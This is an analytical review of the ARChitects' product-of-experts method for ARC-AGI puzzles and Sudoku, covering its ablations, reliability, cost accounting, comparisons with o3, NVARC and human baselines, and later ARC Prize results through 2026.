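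The ARChitects also ran a harder Sudoku test than the trial with half-filled grids. The puzzles came from a collection of three million, most of which have between 23 and 26 of the 81 cells filled in, according to OpenML (2022). They took their 3B Llama, already trained on ARC puzzles, and fine-tuned it on 128,000 Sudokus. They skipped test-time training, since the rules of Sudoku never change, and lowered the threshold to 1%. With one guess per puzzle, the model solved 53% of 1,000 new puzzles.

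On Sudoku, the product chose the correct grid whenever it was among the candidates, so all the failures came from the search. The opposite happened on ARC at low thresholds. But choosing is much easier in Sudoku, because a wrong grid breaks a known rule, for example by repeating a digit in a row, and a few lines of code could find the error. An ARC candidate can look regular and still follow the wrong rule.

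The ARChitects contrast their 53% with leading language models, which they say solve less than 3% on "comparable benchmarks". Their source is *Sudoku-Bench*, by Seely, Imajuku and colleagues (2025), whose puzzles are not comparable. Only 20 of its 100 puzzles are ordinary Sudokus, and those are difficult and handmade. Most of the others add rules written in plain English, such as that the digits along an arrow must add up to the digit in its circle. Many start with few digits or none. The ARChitects' model, with its vocabulary of 64 symbols, couldn't read such rules. The figure of less than 3% also applies only to the 70 full-sized puzzles, of which the best model solved 2.9% in a single response. Including the smaller grids, it solved 14%.

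General models did badly on ordinary Sudokus at the time. Shah and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 3,000 puzzles from the same collection the ARChitects used, with four solved examples each time, and neither model solved any of the puzzles. Karasawa and Ichikawa (2026), in *HRMモデルの Sudoku-Benchへの適用*, tested three models from 2025 on 100 ordinary hand-made puzzles and found success rates between 0% and 4%. They limited the length of most responses, which may have cut some of the reasoning short. Newer models do better. In March 2026, the newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported that GPT-5 High had solved 25.7% of the full-sized puzzles in *Sudoku-Bench*.

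Other specialised models are a fairer comparison because they were also trained on Sudoku, and some do much better than 53%. The model that Shah and colleagues trained to start with the easiest cells reached 94.2% with beam search. It had far more training puzzles than the ARChitects' model, and its test included only puzzles that a solver using seven common strategies could finish. Karasawa and Ichikawa also tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network trained on only 1,000 Sudokus, and it solved 98 of their 100 puzzles. This network updates an internal state over 16 rounds and then outputs the whole grid, instead of writing its answer cell by cell.

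## Testing the accuracy and cost claims, and the method's later record

To find out where their accuracy comes from, Franzen and colleagues started with the fine-tuned model alone and added the other parts of the method in turn. The scores are two-guess accuracies on the 400 public evaluation tasks:

| Method so far | 3B Llama | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, two random samples | 14.9% | 18.3% |
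| + test-time training | 40.9% | 44.5% |
| + one candidate from each of 16 views | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| + product of experts | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| + depth-first search, T = 9% | 61.4% | 71.6% |

Test-time training adds about 26 points with either model. For the 8B model, that is about half of the 53.3-point total gain. The product of experts and the depth-first search, which distinguish this method from its competitors, together add 9.1 points.

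With 16 views, the model generates up to 16 candidates instead of two, and the program submits the two most probable ones instead of whatever the model produced. Some of the 18 points that the 8B model gains at this step may therefore come from having more candidates to choose from, rather than from presenting the task in different orientations.

The order of the steps also affects how much each one seems to contribute. The paper's comparison of selection rules includes the 8B model's results with the last two steps reversed. With greedy candidates, choosing by the highest probability in any view gives 63.3%. Replacing greedy sampling with the depth-first search raises this to only 63.5%, and then switching to the product raises it to 71.6%. In this order, the search adds 0.2 points and the product 8.1, compared with 4.0 and 5.1 in the table above. The search finds more correct grids in either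 order, but they barely raise the score without a good rule for selecting them.

Test-time training might also contribute less if it were added last, since the other parts could partly make up for its absence. Franzen and colleagues don't report a run with everything except test-time training, so the size of that effect is unknown.

### How reliable is the 71.6%?

The score corresponds to 286.5 solved tasks out of 400. If we treat the 400 tasks as a random sample of similar tasks, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points, and the method's true success rate is probably between 67% and 76%.

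The ARChitects compared thresholds and selection rules on the same 400 tasks, which tends to inflate the final result. But choosing the threshold must have had little effect, because accuracy only varies from 70.0% to 71.8% between T = 20% and T = 0.5%, and the team didn't pick the highest-scoring setting. The method also scored 73.3% on ConceptARC with unchanged settings, which is further evidence against heavy tuning.

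This version of the method has no score on hidden tasks, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. Other systems have done worse on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 82.8% on the public tasks and 75.7% on the semi-private ones, or 91.5% and 87.5% when it used far more computing. ARC Prize (2025) measured 32% for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, whose developers had reported 41% on the public set. ARC Prize considered some drop normal, because nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty, but called nine points "on the high side". Drops of this size would put the ARChitects' score on the semi-private tasks between about 63% and 68%.

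The public tasks have also been online since 2019, so they may have been in the base model's original training data. The model probably hadn't memorised many of the answers in a usable form, as it solved only 18.3% of the tasks before test-time training.

### What the two cents cover

The full run with the 8B model took 20 hours and 50 minutes on one RTX 4090. Franzen and colleagues assume a price of 36 cents an hour for this card, which gives

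20.83 hours × $0.36 = $7.50, or 1.9 cents for each of the 400 tasks.

An average task takes a little over three minutes. Test-time training takes 51 seconds, the search takes 86, and scoring the candidates takes most of the remaining 51.

This leaves out the initial fine-tuning, which took 98 hours on an H100. Even at the RTX 4090's price, those hours would add $35, or 8.8 cents per task when spread over the 400 tasks. An H100 is more expensive, and each dollar of its hourly price adds 24.5 cents per task. At an assumed $2 an hour, the total would be about 51 cents per task, 27 times the published figure.

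The more useful figure depends on the purpose. The team has published the fine-tuned model, so anyone who downloads it pays only the running cost. Fine-tuning is also a one-off expense, and spread over 40,000 tasks it would add only half a cent per task at the same assumed price. Neither figure includes the cost of the team's experiments on Lambda's eight-H100 server, which led to the final settings.

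The distinction matters most in comparisons with systems that do all their training during the test. ARC Prize paid $1.48 per task to run the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on 100 tasks, and attributed the high cost to training and answering in a single run. But training can be cheap. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model that trained from scratch in 90 minutes on a consumer graphics card. The 67 cents covers the whole public evaluation set and is less than a tenth of what the ARChitects' method costs to run, even without its initial training, but Vakde's model solves far fewer tasks.

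### People, open systems and o3

Franzen and colleagues write that their method surpasses average human performance, which they give as 60.2%. The figure comes from *H-ARC* (2024), by LeGris, Vong and colleagues, who had people attempt the public tasks. For 97.8% of the evaluation tasks, at least one participant found the answer within two guesses. The method beats the average participant in that one study, but some people do much better. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, reports that two people who attempted the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

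The best earlier open system in the paper's comparison, by Akyürek and colleagues, scored 62.8%. It combined test-time training with BARC, a system by Li and colleagues that solves some tasks by writing a program for the rule and others by writing the output grid directly. The ARChitects scored 8.8 points higher, a lead of about 35 tasks, which is unlikely to be luck. Their claim to the state of the art among open models was therefore well supported in 2025, at least on the public tasks.

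The paper lists OpenAI's o3 at 82.8% and $17 per task. Willison, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, quotes $6,677 for the 400 public tasks, or $16.69 each, so the paper's figures are correct. o3 costs almost 900 times as much to run as the ARChitects' method and scores 11 percentage points higher. Neither price includes the initial training.

The paper omits a second o3 run that scored 91.5% using roughly 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports semi-private scores of 75.7% for the cheaper run and 87.5% for the more expensive one. Only the cheaper run stayed within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit.

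Both runs used a preview model that differed from the o3 OpenAI later released. When ARC Prize tested the released model on the semi-private tasks, it scored 41% with low reasoning effort and 53% with medium. General models in the ARChitects' price range scored much lower. In June 2025, the best one ARC Prize listed at about a cent per task was a version of Grok 3 Mini, which scored 16.5%. The paper's combination of accuracy and price was therefore exceptional when it appeared.

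### The 2025 contest

ARC Prize 2025 used ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but more complex rules. Chollet and colleagues explain that scores on 120 semi-private tasks determined the public leaderboard during the contest, and scores on 120 private tasks determined the final ranking.

The ARChitects first entered a faster version of their existing method. They had already lowered the threshold to 7%, which produced more candidates, so they needed to speed up the scoring. In any one view, all candidates for a task share the same worked examples and test input, so the program now processed this shared part once per view and reused the stored results for every candidate. This made scoring 5.8 times faster, and the team raised the number of scoring views from 8 in their 2024 entry to 32.

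According to the team's account of the contest, published by Lambda, this version had a score of 16.94% on the public leaderboard on 11 August 2025. It had briefly led in July. But the team soon concluded that the approach would not be enough for ARC-AGI-2, even with a starting model trained on more varied data than the paper's.

In the team's view, the model could not revise its first attempt, which some puzzles require, and the augmentations weren't "expressive enough" to compensate for this on the new tasks. The team had particular trouble with tasks that involve simulating a process and with diagonal lines.

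Rotations and reflections help with columns by turning them into rows, but they don't help in the same way with the diagonal lines. A diagonal remains a diagonal in all eight orientations, and its neighboring cells are always about a row's length apart in the text the model reads. No view makes the task easier in this respect, so the product has no better estimate to draw on.

For their final entry, the ARChitects switched to a masked diffusion model, LLaDA-8B. It starts with every cell of the answer blank, predicts all of them together and then revises the whole grid repeatedly. The program ran 102 of these steps per task, each with a new random augmentation, and submitted the two complete grids that came up most often. This count replaced the product of experts, though a grid still had to recur under different augmentations to be chosen.

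The new model needed the size of the output grid in advance, and a second model predicted this correctly about 85% of the time. On evaluation tasks that the team had kept out of training, the main model solved about 30.5% when given the right size. The team therefore expected about 26% overall. The entry scored 21.67% on the public leaderboard and 16.53% on the private tasks, which was enough for second place. The team suspected that they had overfitted, making choices that suited the evaluation tasks better than new ones.

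Chollet and colleagues write that the new system "improved substantially" over the 2024 one. The evidence that it outperforms the improved older method is weaker. The rise from 16.94% to 21.67% on the public leaderboard corresponds to fewer than six tasks, and the team reports no private score for the older method.

### NVARC

The winners of the 2025 contest stayed closer to the ARChitects' 2024 method than the ARChitects did. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of the chip company Nvidia competed as NVARC and scored 24.03% on the private tasks, about nine tasks more than the ARChitects. The public code repository of NVARC lists three components:

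- a pipeline that produced 103,000 synthetic puzzles, which the team expanded to 3.2 million with augmentations
- an improved version of the ARChitects' 2024 solution, built on the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3 4B
- an improved version of the Tiny Recursive Model, a network by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau that repeatedly refines its answer.

The repository doesn't break down NVARC's score by component. ARC Prize (2025) describes the entry as "synthetic-data-driven", which suggests the synthetic puzzles mattered a great deal. The original Tiny Recursive Model, with seven million parameters, reached about 8% on ARC-AGI-2 by itself, so it probably doesn't account for most of the score. The ARChitects' pipeline was clearly useful to NVARC, but this doesn't show how much the product of experts contributed. NVARC's entry cost $0.20 per task, about ten times as much as the ARChitects' run on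 ARC-AGI-1.

ARC Prize also gave *Product of Experts with LLMs* one of eight honourable mentions in its 2025 paper competition.

The pipeline reappeared in the 2026 contest. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger combined NVARC's solution with AlexNot, a program search that uses no neural network. The combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

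### The state of the benchmarks in December 2026

That score was far from enough to win. Yi-Chia Chen took first place with 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). APA-OTS's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), a press release from the winning team, says Chen's system used open-source AI and worked without internet access. Neither source explains how the winning systems chose between candidate answers, so they provide no evidence that any of them used a product of experts.

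Small models have improved quickly too. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. It has less than a hundredth of the parameters of the ARChitects' 8B model but scored about twice what that model did in August 2025.

The best models have little left to gain on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *Results* lists several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 98.5% as of November 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, scored 87.5% in August. New models can still score poorly, as Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did in October with 22.7%.

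The paper's cost advantage has also disappeared. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports 89.0% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks at two cents per task, for a general model with downloadable weights. The model scored 84.0% at its lowest reasoning effort. The ARChitects scored 71.6% on the public tasks, where other systems have tended to do better than on the semi-private ones, so the different test sets are unlikely to explain the gap.

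Differences in training data may explain part of it. The ARChitects fine-tuned their model only on RE-ARC to limit conceptual leakage, while ARC Prize suspected in 2025 that large general models had seen a lot of ARC data. ARC Prize had noticed Gemini 3 Deep Think using the correct ARC colours for the digits in a task, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. It believed this familiarity helped models solve the tasks but could not say how much.
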